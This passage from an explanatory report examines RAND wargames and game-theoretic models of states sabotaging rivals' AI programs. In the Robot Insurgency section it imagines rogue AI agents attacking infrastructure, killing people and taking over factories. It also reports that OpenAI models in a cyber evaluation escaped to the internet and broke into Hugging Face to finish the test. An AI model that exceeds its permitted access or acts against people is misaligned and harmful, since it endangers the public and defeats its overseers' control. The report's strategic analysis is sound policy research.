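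Opponents could also argue that somebody else might have carried out the attacks, in which case sabotaging LING MAO would have punished a government that had only repaired its networks. The uncertainty may have troubled supporters less, because LING MAO was the cause under two of the three explanations, and disabling it might have helped whether the Chinese government was using it or had lost control of it. A player who feared the system's future abilities could want it disabled under all three explanations.

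### "Use it or lose it"

Several players described the situation as "use it or lose it". In nuclear strategy, the phrase refers to a government that fires its missiles because it fears that an enemy is about to destroy them. A state with access to a rival's networks can normally spy on them for years and save the option of sabotage for a war, but in Cyber Surprise the United States was losing its access to Chinese networks because of LING MAO.

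Suppose the expected benefit of sabotage is *S*, the expected harm from retaliation is *R*, and keeping access to the rival's systems for later is worth *W*. Sabotage uses up that access, so it is the better choice only if *S* − *R* is greater than *W*. If there is a chance *d* that the rival will close the access before anyone can use it, the value of waiting falls to (1 − *d*)*W*.

With *S* = 12, *R* = 5 and *W* = 10, sabotage is worth 7 and waiting is worth 10, so the state should wait. Once the chance of losing the access rises above 30%, waiting is worth less than 7 and the state should attack. But if the expected harm from retaliation is 15, sabotage is worth −3, and the state should wait even if it is certain to lose the access. "Use it or lose it" is an argument against waiting, but it can't justify an attack that would do more harm than good.

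This reasoning may explain why players in Cyber Surprise were bolder than participants in the Green and Purple experiments, who mostly chose mild cyber actions. Valeriano and Jensen attributed that restraint to what an attacker loses by revealing a hidden weakness. In RAND's scenario, China was already repairing the weaknesses, so an attacker would lose much less by exploiting them.

In the International Crisis Wargame, by contrast, no team said it used nuclear weapons out of fear that hackers would disable its nuclear command network. Players in Cyber Surprise may have been readier to act on a similar fear because a cyberattack on a software system is a far smaller step than using nuclear weapons. They were also recommending an action in a discussion, while the earlier teams had to write a plan for their country.

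Players' fear of a lasting Chinese advantage worked differently. It raises the expected benefit of sabotage, *S*, because the attack might prevent years of weakness. A state could fear a rival's AI without losing access, or lose access without that fear, but in Cyber Surprise LING MAO caused both problems at once, so the sessions cannot show which of them moved the players. RAND could separate them with two more versions of the scenario, one in which China repairs its networks by ordinary means and one in which it builds LING MAO but leaves the American access open.

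The phrase "use it or lose it" tends to obscure another drawback of sabotage. While the access lasts, it provides information about the rival's system, and players complained that they had too little such information. Using the remaining access to attack LING MAO could have ended American spying sooner than the repairs would have, when the government most needed to know what the system could do.

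### What the players did not know

The players lacked reliable intelligence about LING MAO's capabilities and the progress of comparable American models. An adviser needs to know both to judge whether sabotage is worthwhile. A two-month delay to LING MAO might cancel China's advantage if an American company is about two months from building an equivalent, but it would change little if the nearest American model is two years behind. If American engineers already have such a system, there may be no lasting advantage to prevent.

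Reducing the first gap would require spying on a foreign government, but the United States could reduce the second by talking to its own companies. Players whose government knows little about its own country's laboratories may overestimate a rival's lead and favor an attack they would reject if they knew more. They could also underestimate the lead. RAND might learn which error is more common by giving some groups an accurate briefing on American models and comparing their recommendations with those of the other groups.

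Participants repeatedly said that governments needed clearer playbooks before such a crisis for protecting infrastructure, managing economic disruption and coordinating with allies. This is harder because AI that quickly finds flaws and writes software could compress years of developments in cyber conflict into months. Players in the CSIS cyberattack games were also short of time, and warned that preparing a cyberattack on Russia would take weeks. Existing access to a rival's networks is valuable partly because a government cannot create it during a crisis.

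RAND later combined Cyber Surprise with four other scenarios in a synthesis of 26 games held between June 2025 and February 2026. The others were Business and Civil Society, European Energy, Geopolitics of Energy on the Korean Peninsula, and Remote Control. Themes that appear across all 26 games are useful for general planning, but they cannot supply the missing rate, because a scenario about energy in Europe may not give players a rival AI system to sabotage.

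### Two Moonshots and the value of being first

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of Two Moonshots, a scenario in which players face a possible future Chinese lead in AI. In the first turn, US intelligence learns that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a program to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company claims to have passed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support.

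Players disagreed about what China would gain by reaching AGI first. Some thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage, an extra benefit for the state that reaches it before its rivals. These players wanted a more aggressive response, fast enough to bypass the government's normal procedures. They also gave more serious thought to options that might help American AI development but make relations with China less stable. Players wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether any such advantage would last.

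Players' estimates of how much time they had depended on what they meant by AGI. A player who thinks AGI can quickly improve itself may believe the government has weeks to act, while one who thinks of it as software that does office work as well as people may expect the competition to last for years. Both could accept the company's test result and still recommend different policies.

Players also disagreed about the dangers of AI. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended countering China's progress or speeding up American progress. Those who emphasized safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing. Their preference differs from the outcome that Root (2026) derives for a single round of play in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, where both states choose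 sabotage although cooperation would bring more growth.

Concern about safety may not always make people cautious about sabotage. In Intelligence Rising, rival governments sometimes used physical force against companies that ignored safety. A player in Two Moonshots who thought that any AGI built in a 12-month rush would be dangerous could likewise have favored force against the Chinese program. Predd and colleagues report that safety concerns led players towards an agreement instead, so this was at least a common response in these six runs.

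It's less clear whether any players proposed sabotage. Predd and colleagues don't mention it in their summary, though they refer to "actions to counter China's AI progress." That phrase could include a cyberattack, but also tighter controls on chip exports. The measures they name are domestic. Players often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation, and they identified ways to give AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Two Moonshots is therefore evidence that belief in a first-mover advantage is associated with more aggressive advice, but it doesn't show that the advice included sabotage.

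The direction of causation is also uncertain. The exercises did not assign beliefs to players at random, so people who already favored a hard line on China may have found the idea of a decisive first-mover advantage more convincing. An experiment could test this by giving half the groups an intelligence assessment saying the advantage would last for decades and the other half one saying it would disappear within months.

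The two scenarios differed in ways that could explain why sabotage was prominent in only one of them. In Two Moonshots, the Chinese program was still a plan, so there was no working system to attack. An American company appeared to be ahead by the second turn, and American access to Chinese networks was not disappearing. In Cyber Surprise, China had a working system, and the United States seemed to be behind and would soon lose its means of attack. This fits the idea that players turn to sabotage when they fear that a rival's lead will last and that their chance to act is ending. However, different people played the two scenarios, and there was only one scenario of each kind, so many other explanations are possible.

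### Robot Insurgency and the question of blame

In Robot Insurgency, the players' side comes under cyberattack. In the first turn, an attack on vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. Intelligence agencies report similar attacks worldwide, and nobody knows who is responsible. One week later in the scenario, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and have begun to take over factories, and no one knows why.

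RAND ran the scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In every session the players argued about who was to blame, because the answer determined what they wanted to do:

| Suspected attacker | Response that players favored | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
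| Terrorists | Form a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| A rogue AI agent | Shut down or isolate networks quickly, before the agent can spread | Necessary partner |

Players saw these responses as mutually exclusive. The United States could hardly mobilize against China around Taiwan and ask for its close help with a global emergency in the same week. A group that chose mobilization in the first turn would have antagonized the country whose help it needed in the second turn.

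The players in Robot Insurgency were far less passive than the American teams in the Naval War College games of 2011–2016, although they were discussing what they would do if China turned out to be guilty. They proposed going beyond retaliation in kind, such as shutting off power in a Chinese city, because they thought the cyberattack might be the opening move in a Chinese campaign and wanted to get ahead of it. A government whose largest AI data center failed during a crisis over Taiwan could make the same assumption, even if the attacker only wanted to delay a training run. That assumption would be less natural in peacetime if nobody had died.

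In the CSIS games, doubt about who was responsible made officials slow and tentative. One player wanted to "stall for time, yet take forceful action" (quoted in the copy of the CSIS report on the website The Republic of Agora, 2025). Players in Robot Insurgency, by contrast, told Smith and colleagues that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would move them towards more aggressive and preventive measures. A saboteur who hopes that doubt will protect it therefore has to consider what the victim fears will happen next. A single failed training run might look like an isolated fault, but several in a month could alarm the victim before it had any proof.

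Players also looked for "no-regret" responses that would make sense whoever had attacked. They chose to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure and military systems, prepare to neutralize dangerous robots and vehicles, and isolate data centers that might be compromised. If the government cut an AI company's data center off from outside networks as a precaution, work there might stop, so a saboteur could delay the company without damaging anything.

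At least some players in every session wanted a plan for quickly developing and deploying AI for cyberdefense during an attack. Smith and colleagues list this under keeping AI research and development going. Such an attack could therefore make the victim more determined to develop advanced AI, the opposite of what someone sabotaging an AI project would want. However, the players were thinking about defending power and water systems, so they might not react the same way to an attack on the AI project itself.

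Once they knew the attacker was an AI, all four groups wanted to strike back at it but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. An American strike on an agent that had spread around the world would hit machines in many countries, and could look like sabotage to the governments that owned them, including China's. Players in every session thought cooperation with China would be vital against a rogue AI, and suggested setting up a private channel for it in advance.

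In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models, while taking a cyber evaluation, had reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, an online community where developers share AI models. According to CSIS, they did so to complete the test. A government that finds an intruder in one of its AI laboratories now has a documented reason to ask whether a rival state sent it or whether a company's model escaped its control. Players in Robot Insurgency wanted to be able to tell an accident from a deliberate attack for much the same reason.

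The argument over blame does not seem to have depended on who the players were. All four groups discussed who was responsible and changed their preferred response accordingly. Of the 50 players across the four sessions, 17 were current or former government principals or staff. Eleven of them made up the entire fourth group, while nine of the 12 people in the third were junior analysts.

The exercise's relevance to AI sabotage is also limited by its scenario. Smith and colleagues chose to emphasize loss of control over AI, and the attack they depicted killed people and struck many countries at once. Sabotaging a training run would do neither. The exercise supports the claim that a government's response depends on whom it blames, but it can't show whether the same government would treat the ruining of an AI model as an act of war.

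### Attacks on AI infrastructure at home

The Societal Warfare games come closer to the victim's side of an AI race because the attacker's final target is AI infrastructure. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven two-hour games held between June 2025 and April 2026. The players, who included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers, all acted as members of the Principals Committee.

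In the scenario, China runs an influence campaign in the United States that exploits existing anger about jobs lost to AI and fears about AI safety. The campaign then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. On Delaney's escalation ladder, these attacks are closest to sabotage by hired criminals, one step above cyberattacks.

Players struggled to identify who was responsible and choose a response in time to be useful. Protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attack were hard to tell apart. The players concluded that Chinese messages succeeded because their audience already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the messages were especially persuasive. Attribution is therefore harder than in the Naval War College games, where the organizers named the attacker. When many Americans dislike data centers for their own reasons, a damaged data center has many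 domestic suspects, and a foreign government that encouraged the attackers may have left little evidence of its role.

A domestic campaign of this kind could also conceal cyber sabotage. If somebody disabled a data center's cooling system, investigators would have to consider an angry employee, a local activist and a foreign intelligence service. Players in the CSIS game blamed China despite weak evidence, partly because it had an obvious motive. But a motive to slow American AI companies would not distinguish China from other suspects if some Americans had the same motive.

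Players also thought that ordinary diplomatic, economic and cyber responses might be too weak against a fast campaign that mixed several kinds of attack. RAND recommends "asymmetric response options", which differ in kind from the attack, along with clear escalation strategies and agreements made with AI developers before a crisis begins. It also recommends building ways for allies to identify attackers and respond together.

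If officials find their usual responses inadequate, they might do too little, or they might respond more forcefully. The published findings do not show which the players preferred. They include no count of groups that recommended retaliation and no comparison with a cyberattack on the same infrastructure. The seven games are therefore good evidence that an attack on AI infrastructure could leave the victim arguing for too long about who was responsible, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a victim would retaliate once it knew.

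State and local officials might face such a campaign before the federal government did, without clear information from federal agencies or much understanding of the AI systems involved. Federal officials could also lack a clear picture if an AI company were sabotaged, since the company's own engineers would probably see the damage first. Players in Robot Insurgency noted that the government would depend on information from the owners of the affected networks, and that most people with the skills to analyze an AI system work in the private sector. The president's advisers might have to decide whether to blame China based on the account of a company that had reasons to call its own mistake an attack.

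## Breakwater, RAND's game about attacking a rival's AI program

Breakwater is a RAND game about when rivals in the race to AGI would attack each other's AI programs. Sabotage is its main subject, whereas in RAND's Cyber Surprise exercises it was one of several responses players could recommend once a crisis had begun. RAND published an overview of the game in April 2026, when its researchers had begun playing it, and describes the results as "initial observations and hypotheses from early plays". The results still need testing in further plays and cannot show how often governments would attack.

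### What the game is meant to find out

RAND is concerned that the United States or China might attack parts of the other's "AI ecosystem" to improve its own chances in the race. The attacker could use cyber operations, military force or other means outside normal peacetime statecraft. Besides laboratories and training runs, the ecosystem could include chip suppliers and the power stations that serve data centers. Ordinary spying presumably does not count as an attack, since governments do it all the time, and stealing a model's weights is a borderline case. Intelligence Rising's facilitators grouped theft with sabotage, so attacks in the two games may not be comparable.

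RAND considers that a state may attack to secure a lead or to keep its rival from reaching AGI first. Even the state in front could attack to stop the gap from closing, but its own project is the more valuable target if the rival retaliates in kind.

The researchers want to know under what conditions competitors would take such preventive actions. They also ask how beliefs about the pace of AI development affect players' strategies and willingness to take risks, and what makes the competition more or less stable over time. RAND could not answer that last question with the one-sided exercises in its *Infinite Potential* series.

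RAND says the questions matter most because preventive attacks could lead to armed conflict and "potentially catastrophic escalation". A useful game therefore has to follow events after the first attack. A rivalry may be fairly stable if two teams each sabotage the other once and then stop, but one in which rare attacks lead to war is much more dangerous than one would guess from the number of attacks.

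Breakwater came from RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence, which had already built Tsunami, a broader game about AGI and international politics. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes that game, in which national leaders have to develop AGI and bring it into their societies while dealing with economic, military and cultural problems. RAND started both projects itself and paid for them from its own income and gifts.

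### One decision about sabotage

Beliefs about the race matter a great deal to a player considering sabotage, as an example with invented numbers (not Breakwater's rules) shows. Suppose a state expects to reach AGI in 18 months and thinks its rival will get there in 12. It can spend more on research and get there two months sooner, delay the rival by three months with a cyberattack on its training, or delay it by 12 months by destroying its main data centers with missiles.

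| Move | Rival reaches AGI | Own state reaches AGI | Position at the finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Month 12 | Month 18 | 6 months behind |
| Spend more on research | Month 12 | Month 16 | 4 months behind |
| Cyber sabotage | Month 15 | Month 18 | 3 months behind |
| Cyber sabotage and more spending | Month 15 | Month 16 | 1 month behind |
| Cyber sabotage, and the rival does the same in return | Month 15 | Month 21 | 6 months behind |
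| Missile strike | Month 24 | Month 18 | 6 months ahead |

Cyber sabotage halves the rival's lead at much less risk than a missile strike, so it looks attractive if a shorter gap means a smaller danger. But if the first state to reach AGI will dominate the other for good, cyber sabotage achieves nothing here because the rival still finishes first, and only the strike changes the winner. A player who believes this could therefore choose the strike, unless they expected to repeat the cyberattack several times or thought the two projects were nearly level.

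If the rival retaliates in kind, the attacker's gain is canceled, but both projects finish three months later than they would have. A player who wants to win would consider this a failure, while one who thinks both states are moving too fast to be safe might welcome it. Researchers would need to ask players why they attacked, since the move looks the same in both cases.

The state's intelligence may also be wrong. If the rival is really 20 months from AGI, the state is already two months ahead, and attacking would risk a conflict to catch a rival that is behind it. Players in Cyber Surprise complained about this kind of uncertainty. A game where both teams can see each other's progress leaves out a major cause of mistaken attacks, and probably also some of the doubt that would make a cautious leader wait.

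Now suppose the rival is 60 months from AGI and the would-be attacker is 66, so the gap is still six months. If extra spending speeds up the remaining work by the same proportion as before, it saves the would-be attacker about seven months, enough to overtake a rival that doesn't respond. The longer timeline gives the would-be attacker a peaceful way to catch up that it lacked in the first example. It also gives the rival more time to match the spending or to retaliate for an attack.

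Short timelines also make punishment a weaker deterrent. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* reaches this conclusion about agreements to slow down, using a mathematical model in which states can comply, race openly or cheat in secret. As AGI appears closer, there is less time to punish a cheater, until only penalties tied to what happens after AGI arrives might still work. The same reasoning applies to a saboteur who expects the race to end before the victim can respond, though a short race also gives the saboteur less time to prepare the attack.

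### Fear of losing everything

Two days before the Breakwater overview, RAND published *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), by the policy researcher David Frelinger and the political scientist Karl Mueller. They argue that the United States should put avoiding disaster on the way to AGI ahead of winning the race. Their argument is based on an analysis of the rivalry, not on findings from Breakwater, but it covers much of what the game is meant to explore.

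In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), Mueller argues that it is dangerous for governments to believe that one state will inevitably dominate the world after crossing some AGI threshold, because they then concentrate on winning and neglect the stability of the race. Frelinger adds that governments act on what they expect to happen, and that they can easily misread each other's expectations. He describes some of their fears about AGI as "self-induced". On this view, a rivalry can become unstable before either side has gained much from AI.

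Frelinger also expects the transition to last longer than many people imagine, with AI advancing at different speeds in different fields. That would weaken the case for an early attack. A state that fell behind in software engineering might still be ahead in military uses of AI, and a state that lost a lead might recover it. In the example above, the rival would not win outright in month 12.

Frelinger and Mueller took the word "rideout" from nuclear strategy, where it meant absorbing an attack without having to respond at once. In the 1950s, the United States and the Soviet Union each feared that the other would disarm it in a surprise attack. By the later 1960s, both had weapons that could survive a first strike, so leaders had more options and crises became less intense. Frelinger says the system became more forgiving of errors because leaders no longer had to treat each decision as a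 matter of life or death.

Their proposals for AI include making the AI ecosystem more resilient. If backups and spare capacity cut the delay from a cyberattack to two weeks, a rival would have much less reason to attempt one. The victim would also have less reason to respond to a suspicious failure before knowing the cause, since it could absorb the loss while engineers investigated.

The nuclear comparison has a weakness, however. When both sides have missile forces that can survive an attack, each can still retaliate and neither can disarm the other, whereas an AI project that can survive an attack protects its owner's lead. The trailing state still loses the race and can no longer use cyberattacks to prevent that, which might make force more tempting. Resilience calms the rivalry only if the trailing state thinks it can accept being second.

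Another of their proposals partly addresses this objection. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to develop ways to counter an adversary's fast-improving military AI, so that a rival's breakthrough would be less likely to lead to aggression. A state confident that it could defend itself against a more advanced rival would have less reason to sabotage that rival's project. China would need similar confidence for the rivalry to be stable on both sides, but American measures to counter its military AI might reduce that confidence.

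Their strategy is also meant to work without slowing AI down. Mueller doubts that governments can control the pace of the technology much or see far ahead, and compares the race to steering a boat through rapids. This is a useful criticism of any game in which a national team decides how fast its AI advances. Such a team can accept a deal or stop a project whenever it likes, while a real government might discover that its companies had gone further than it knew. Intelligence Rising partly avoids this problem by giving companies their own teams.

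### What the rules could produce by themselves

Frelinger and Mueller's argument implies that a game's ending affects how often players attack. If the first team to reach AGI wins and play stops, the designers have built in the belief that Mueller thinks is dangerous. Players who attack are then responding sensibly to the scoring, and little can be learned from their behavior about whether leaders would see the real race the same way. If play continues for several years after the first AGI, players can discover that a lead is smaller or shorter than they feared, and the attacker has to face the victim's anger.

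A game's payoffs can matter as much as its ending. In the simplest of Root's models, the payoffs alone lead to mutual sabotage, even though no player is afraid, angry or badly informed. A wargame with similar incentives would tend to produce the same result with any careful players. Researchers could test whether players were responding to the scoring by keeping the scenario the same and changing what a team gains by finishing first.

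Even the wording of a goal may change the outcome. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a wargame in which AI players controlled Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute. Changing one side's stated objective changed whether the game escalated. The effect could be smaller in Breakwater, since AI players may follow written instructions more literally than people do. Still, an American team could reasonably be told either to "reach AGI first" or to "keep the country safe during the race to AGI," and the first instruction gives it an obvious reason to attack that the second may not.

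The designers also choose the consequences of each kind of attack. If cyber sabotage uses few of a team's resources, stays hidden most of the time and reliably delays the rival, while a missile strike always starts a war, players will use cyberattacks before force. Most escalation ladders predict that order, but in this case the designers will have built it into the game. The order would be better evidence if players still followed it in versions of the game where cyberattacks often failed or the victim usually identified the attacker. Without real data on how long sabotage delays a rival, researchers would learn more from trying several values than from looking for a single realistic one.

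### Early plays

Designers often change a new game between sessions when players misunderstand a rule or find a move that wins every time. This improves the game but makes its early results hard to combine, because a change in the number of attacks may come from the new rule. According to League and Dawson, wargames normally have few runs and uncontrolled variables, so the problem is not unique to RAND.

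Early plays are still a good source of hypotheses. If even one team attacks for a reason the designers had not considered, that shows the reason can occur to people. But the plays that suggested a hypothesis cannot also confirm it. If researchers notice that the teams that attacked all believed AGI was near, those teams may have had many other things in common too. The researchers need to write down their prediction and then test it in new plays to find out whether the pattern was a coincidence.

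Breakwater's question about timelines would suit such a test. Researchers could randomly tell some groups that AGI is probably a year away and others that it is probably ten years away, leaving everything else unchanged. If 70% of groups would attack in the first case and 30% in the second, RAND would need about 24 plays of each version, or 48 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting that very large difference by the usual statistical standard. That is feasible, since RAND ran about as many Day After sessions in a year, though they were short and spread over several scenarios. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 60% against 40%, would take roughly 100 plays of each version.

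### Players who know what the game is about

Players who know that researchers are studying attacks on AI programs may behave differently as a result. Some will attack because the game seems to be about attacking and a session without an attack would feel like a failure. Others may hold back because they guess that the organizers worry about escalation, or because they don't want colleagues to see them start a war. These effects push in opposite directions, so players' knowledge of the subject does not necessarily make attacks more common in a game than in reality.

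Even if the countries were invented, players who saw a score for AI progress and a list of ways to reduce the other side's score would soon understand what the designers were interested in. Players in Intelligence Rising attacked rivals' AI projects without any such list, but researchers can't infer from this how much more often players would attack if the rules suggested it.

Comparing Breakwater with a broader game would give some idea of how much its focus on attacks affects how often players attack. In Tsunami, national leaders face many consequences of AGI, so players have other things to do than attack the rival's laboratories. If similar players attacked about as often in a game of that kind as in Breakwater, the focus on attacks would matter less. But the two games also have different rules, so a cleaner test would use two versions of one game with the same AI race, add many unrelated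 crises to one version, and assign groups to the versions at random.

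## Why a decisive AI lead could make sabotage attractive

RAND built Breakwater to find out when governments would attack a rival's AI program. Two theoretical studies, also published by RAND, suggest answers. One examines when a state would rather attack than fall behind in the race to AGI. In the other, Philip Root models the race as a series of games between the United States and China.

### Attacking before the balance shifts

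A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger. It differs from a preemptive attack, which a state launches because it thinks the enemy is about to strike. A state may have a reason for a preventive attack even if its rival has no hostile plans, because those plans could change once the rival is strong. The rival can promise to use its power gently, but nobody could enforce that promise afterwards. The political scientist James Fearon described this as a commitment problem in a 1995 article on the causes of war. This problem is different from the "use it or lose it" reasoning in RAND's Cyber Surprise exercises, where players feared losing their means of attack.

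An attack is worthwhile for a state if *q* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *L* is the loss the state expects from its rival's lead, *q* is the amount by which the attack would lower the chance of that loss, and *C* is what the state would lose by attacking, including through any retaliation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the state loses 10 for every year its rival stays ahead. It loses 5 if it uses cyber sabotage, which lowers the rival's chance of gaining the lead by 10 percentage points. It loses 70 if it launches a missile strike, which lowers that chance by 60 points.

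| How long the rival's lead would last | Expected loss | Net gain from cyber sabotage | Net gain from a missile strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 30 | −2 | −52 |
| 10 years | 100 | 5 | −10 |
| 20 years | 200 | 15 | 50 |

With these numbers, cyber sabotage is the best choice if the state expects the lead to last between 5 and 13 years. If the state expects a shorter lead, it should do nothing, and if it expects a longer one, it should use missiles. Other numbers would move these limits, but sabotage is the best choice over some middle range whenever it achieves more relative to its downsides than a strike does.

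### RAND's study of preventive attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether AGI could tempt states to go to war, either to secure its advantages for themselves or to deny them to a rival. RAND published the study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. It describes four variables that create or relieve the pressure to attack:

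- the expected shift in the balance of power, including how fast it will come and how long it will last
- the effectiveness of the different kinds of preventive attack
- the costs of those attacks
- how inevitable a conflict with the rival seems, whether as a war or as extreme demands from a rival that has grown stronger.

In the example above, the expected shift determines *L*, while effectiveness and cost correspond to *q* and *C*. The last variable affects both sides of the comparison, because a leader who is sure that the rival will exploit its lead expects to lose more, and one who thinks war is coming anyway risks less by provoking it.

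Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, discusses the study in his newsletter *Import AI 430*. He reports that a preventive attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a durable advantage for whoever develops it first. If AI instead spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind may think it has time to catch up, like the state in the example that expects to trail for only three years.

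Burdette and Demelash analyzed three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Their description of the leaders who might gamble on war helps to explain why. These leaders would have to believe that AGI will shift power decisively, that the shift is irreversible, that it will leave them at the mercy of enemies who want to destroy them, that force can prevent it, and that the attack will not start a general war. If leaders had a 50% chance of holding each belief, and the beliefs were independent, they would hold all five about 3% of the time. The beliefs are probably correlated, so the true chance could be higher.

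A government could choose cyber sabotage without holding all of these beliefs. If the attack is cheap, the government doesn't need to think that its enemies want to destroy it. It may also worry less about starting a general war. Sabotage could therefore be frequent even if war is unlikely, but the study assesses the chance of war and doesn't estimate how often covert operations would occur.

Burdette and Demelash also found that a preventive attack is relatively more likely to be an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This reverses the usual picture, in which the state that is behind attacks the leader, as the "bad losers" did in Intelligence Rising. This is possibly because a state that already has AGI knows what it would lose and may have better weapons, while a state without it has to act on a guess. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*,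 a collection of essays from Perry World House and RAND (2025), considers whether the uncertain period before AGI or the race itself is more dangerous. A wargame that stops when the first team reaches AGI would miss an attack meant to protect a monopoly, because it ends just as the monopoly begins.

A state that is ahead may be able to reassure its rival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could credibly promise not to abuse a decisive advantage. This is hardest if rivals are already very confident that it would abuse one, and easier if they are unsure. Suppose a rival would lose 100 if the United States abused its lead, and cyber sabotage is worthwhile when the expected loss is above 50, as in the example. A rival that puts the chance of abuse at 60% would attack, but would not if reassurance lowered its estimate to 40%. If it began at 95%, the same 20-point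 reduction would leave the expected loss at 75, and sabotage would still be worthwhile.

### The prisoner's dilemma in Root's model

Root starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. The United States and China each choose once between cooperation and sabotage. Four payoffs define a game of this kind:

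- Temptation is the payoff to a state that sabotages a rival that cooperates.
- Reward is the payoff to each state if both cooperate.
- Punishment is the payoff to each state if both sabotage.
- The sucker's payoff goes to a state that cooperates and suffers sabotage.

The game is a prisoner's dilemma if temptation is the highest payoff, followed by reward, punishment and the sucker's payoff. Sabotage is then the dominant choice, meaning that each state does better by sabotaging whatever its rival does. Root finds that mutual cooperation yields the highest economic growth, but that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium, in which neither state can do better by changing only its own choice.

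A state that cares about being ahead as well as being rich may choose sabotage even if it slows its own growth. The following numbers are invented, not Root's. If neither of two states sabotages the other, both economies grow by 8%. If only one does, it grows by 6% because it loses trade and pays for the attack, while its victim grows by 2%. If both do, each grows by 1%. Each state values a one-point lead in growth as much as one point of its own growth, and minds being a point behind just as much. A state that sabotages a cooperative rival therefore gets 6 for its growth and 4 for its lead, a total of 10, compared with 8 if neither sabotages the other.

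| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States cooperates | Both get 8 | United States gets −2, China gets 10 |
| United States sabotages | United States gets 10, China gets −2 | Both get 1 |

Sabotage gives the United States a higher payoff whatever China does: 10 instead of 8 if China cooperates, and 1 instead of −2 if China sabotages. China faces the same choice, so both sabotage and each gets 1, although each would get 8 if both cooperated.

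The result depends on how much the states value being ahead. If they cared only about growth, they would always cooperate, because sabotage would give them 6 points instead of 8 against a cooperative rival and 1 instead of 2 against a hostile one. If a point of lead were worth 0.3 points of growth, each state would do best by matching its rival, so it should cooperate if it thought the rival was more than 20% likely to do the same. Sabotage becomes the better choice whatever the rival does only when a point of lead is worth more than half a point of growth. A government that expected an AI lead to settle who dominates whom would probably value a lead much more than that.

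### Wonder weapons and repeated play

Root then adds "wonder weapons", destabilizing weapons that might come with an AGI breakthrough. Suppose they raise the payoff for sabotaging a cooperative rival from 10 to 50, since the saboteur would get the weapons first. Sabotage was already the better choice, so behavior in a single game doesn't change. But a state would now accept a penalty of up to 42 to sabotage a cooperative rival, compared with 2 before, so sanctions that were once a sufficient threat would no longer deter it.

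Repeated play usually helps players to cooperate, because a player who cheats today can expect punishment tomorrow. Suppose each state cooperates until the other sabotages it, and sabotages in every round after that. Cooperation then pays if the chance of another round is at least

(temptation − reward) ÷ (temptation − punishment).

With the original payoffs, cooperation holds only if the chance of another round is at least (10 − 8) ÷ (10 − 1), or about 22%. With wonder weapons, the minimum rises to (50 − 8) ÷ (50 − 1), or about 86%. The states could therefore cooperate for a long time while AGI seemed distant, but sabotage would become the better choice once the chance that AGI would end the race before the next round exceeded about 14%.

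Secrecy also weakens cooperation. If a victim noticed only one act of sabotage in four, the chance of another round would have to be at least 53% for cooperation to hold, even without wonder weapons. Threats of retaliation are therefore less effective against cyber sabotage that looks like an ordinary software fault.

Root finds that repeated play makes the race more competitive and less stable, the opposite of the textbook result. This could be because the textbook game has the same payoffs in every round, while in an AI race the prize may seem larger and the remaining rounds fewer as AGI approaches. Another possible reason is that sabotage in one round can leave the victim weaker in the next, so the players do not start again as equals.

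Root then adds the possibility of preemptive strikes. If a first strike destroyed the victim's ability to hit back, the saboteur in the example would get 10 in every round instead of 10 once and 1 afterwards. That is more than the 8 it gets from cooperating, so even an endless race would not deter it. A state that feared such a strike would also have a reason to attack first.

### When catastrophe threatens both sides

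Root also includes dangers that build up over time and threaten both states, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous AI, and misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. These dangers could create conditions for the states to cooperate on preventing the spread of AGI.

In the worked example, suppose laboratories under attack cut corners, so that each state's sabotage adds 5 to the loss both states expect from a catastrophe. Sabotaging a cooperative rival is now worth 5, less than the 8 from cooperating. If the rival sabotages, sabotaging back yields −9 and cooperating yields −7. Cooperation is therefore better whatever the rival does. With wonder weapons, though, sabotaging a cooperative rival would still be worth 45. Shared danger changes the choice only if it is large compared with what a state expects to gain by being first.

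*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar problem with deploying AGI, although "preemption" there means deploying first, not attacking. In the paper's "suicide region", states deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by doing so, because letting the rival deploy first would be worse. Voluntary pauses are unlikely to work in this region because they leave these payoffs unchanged.

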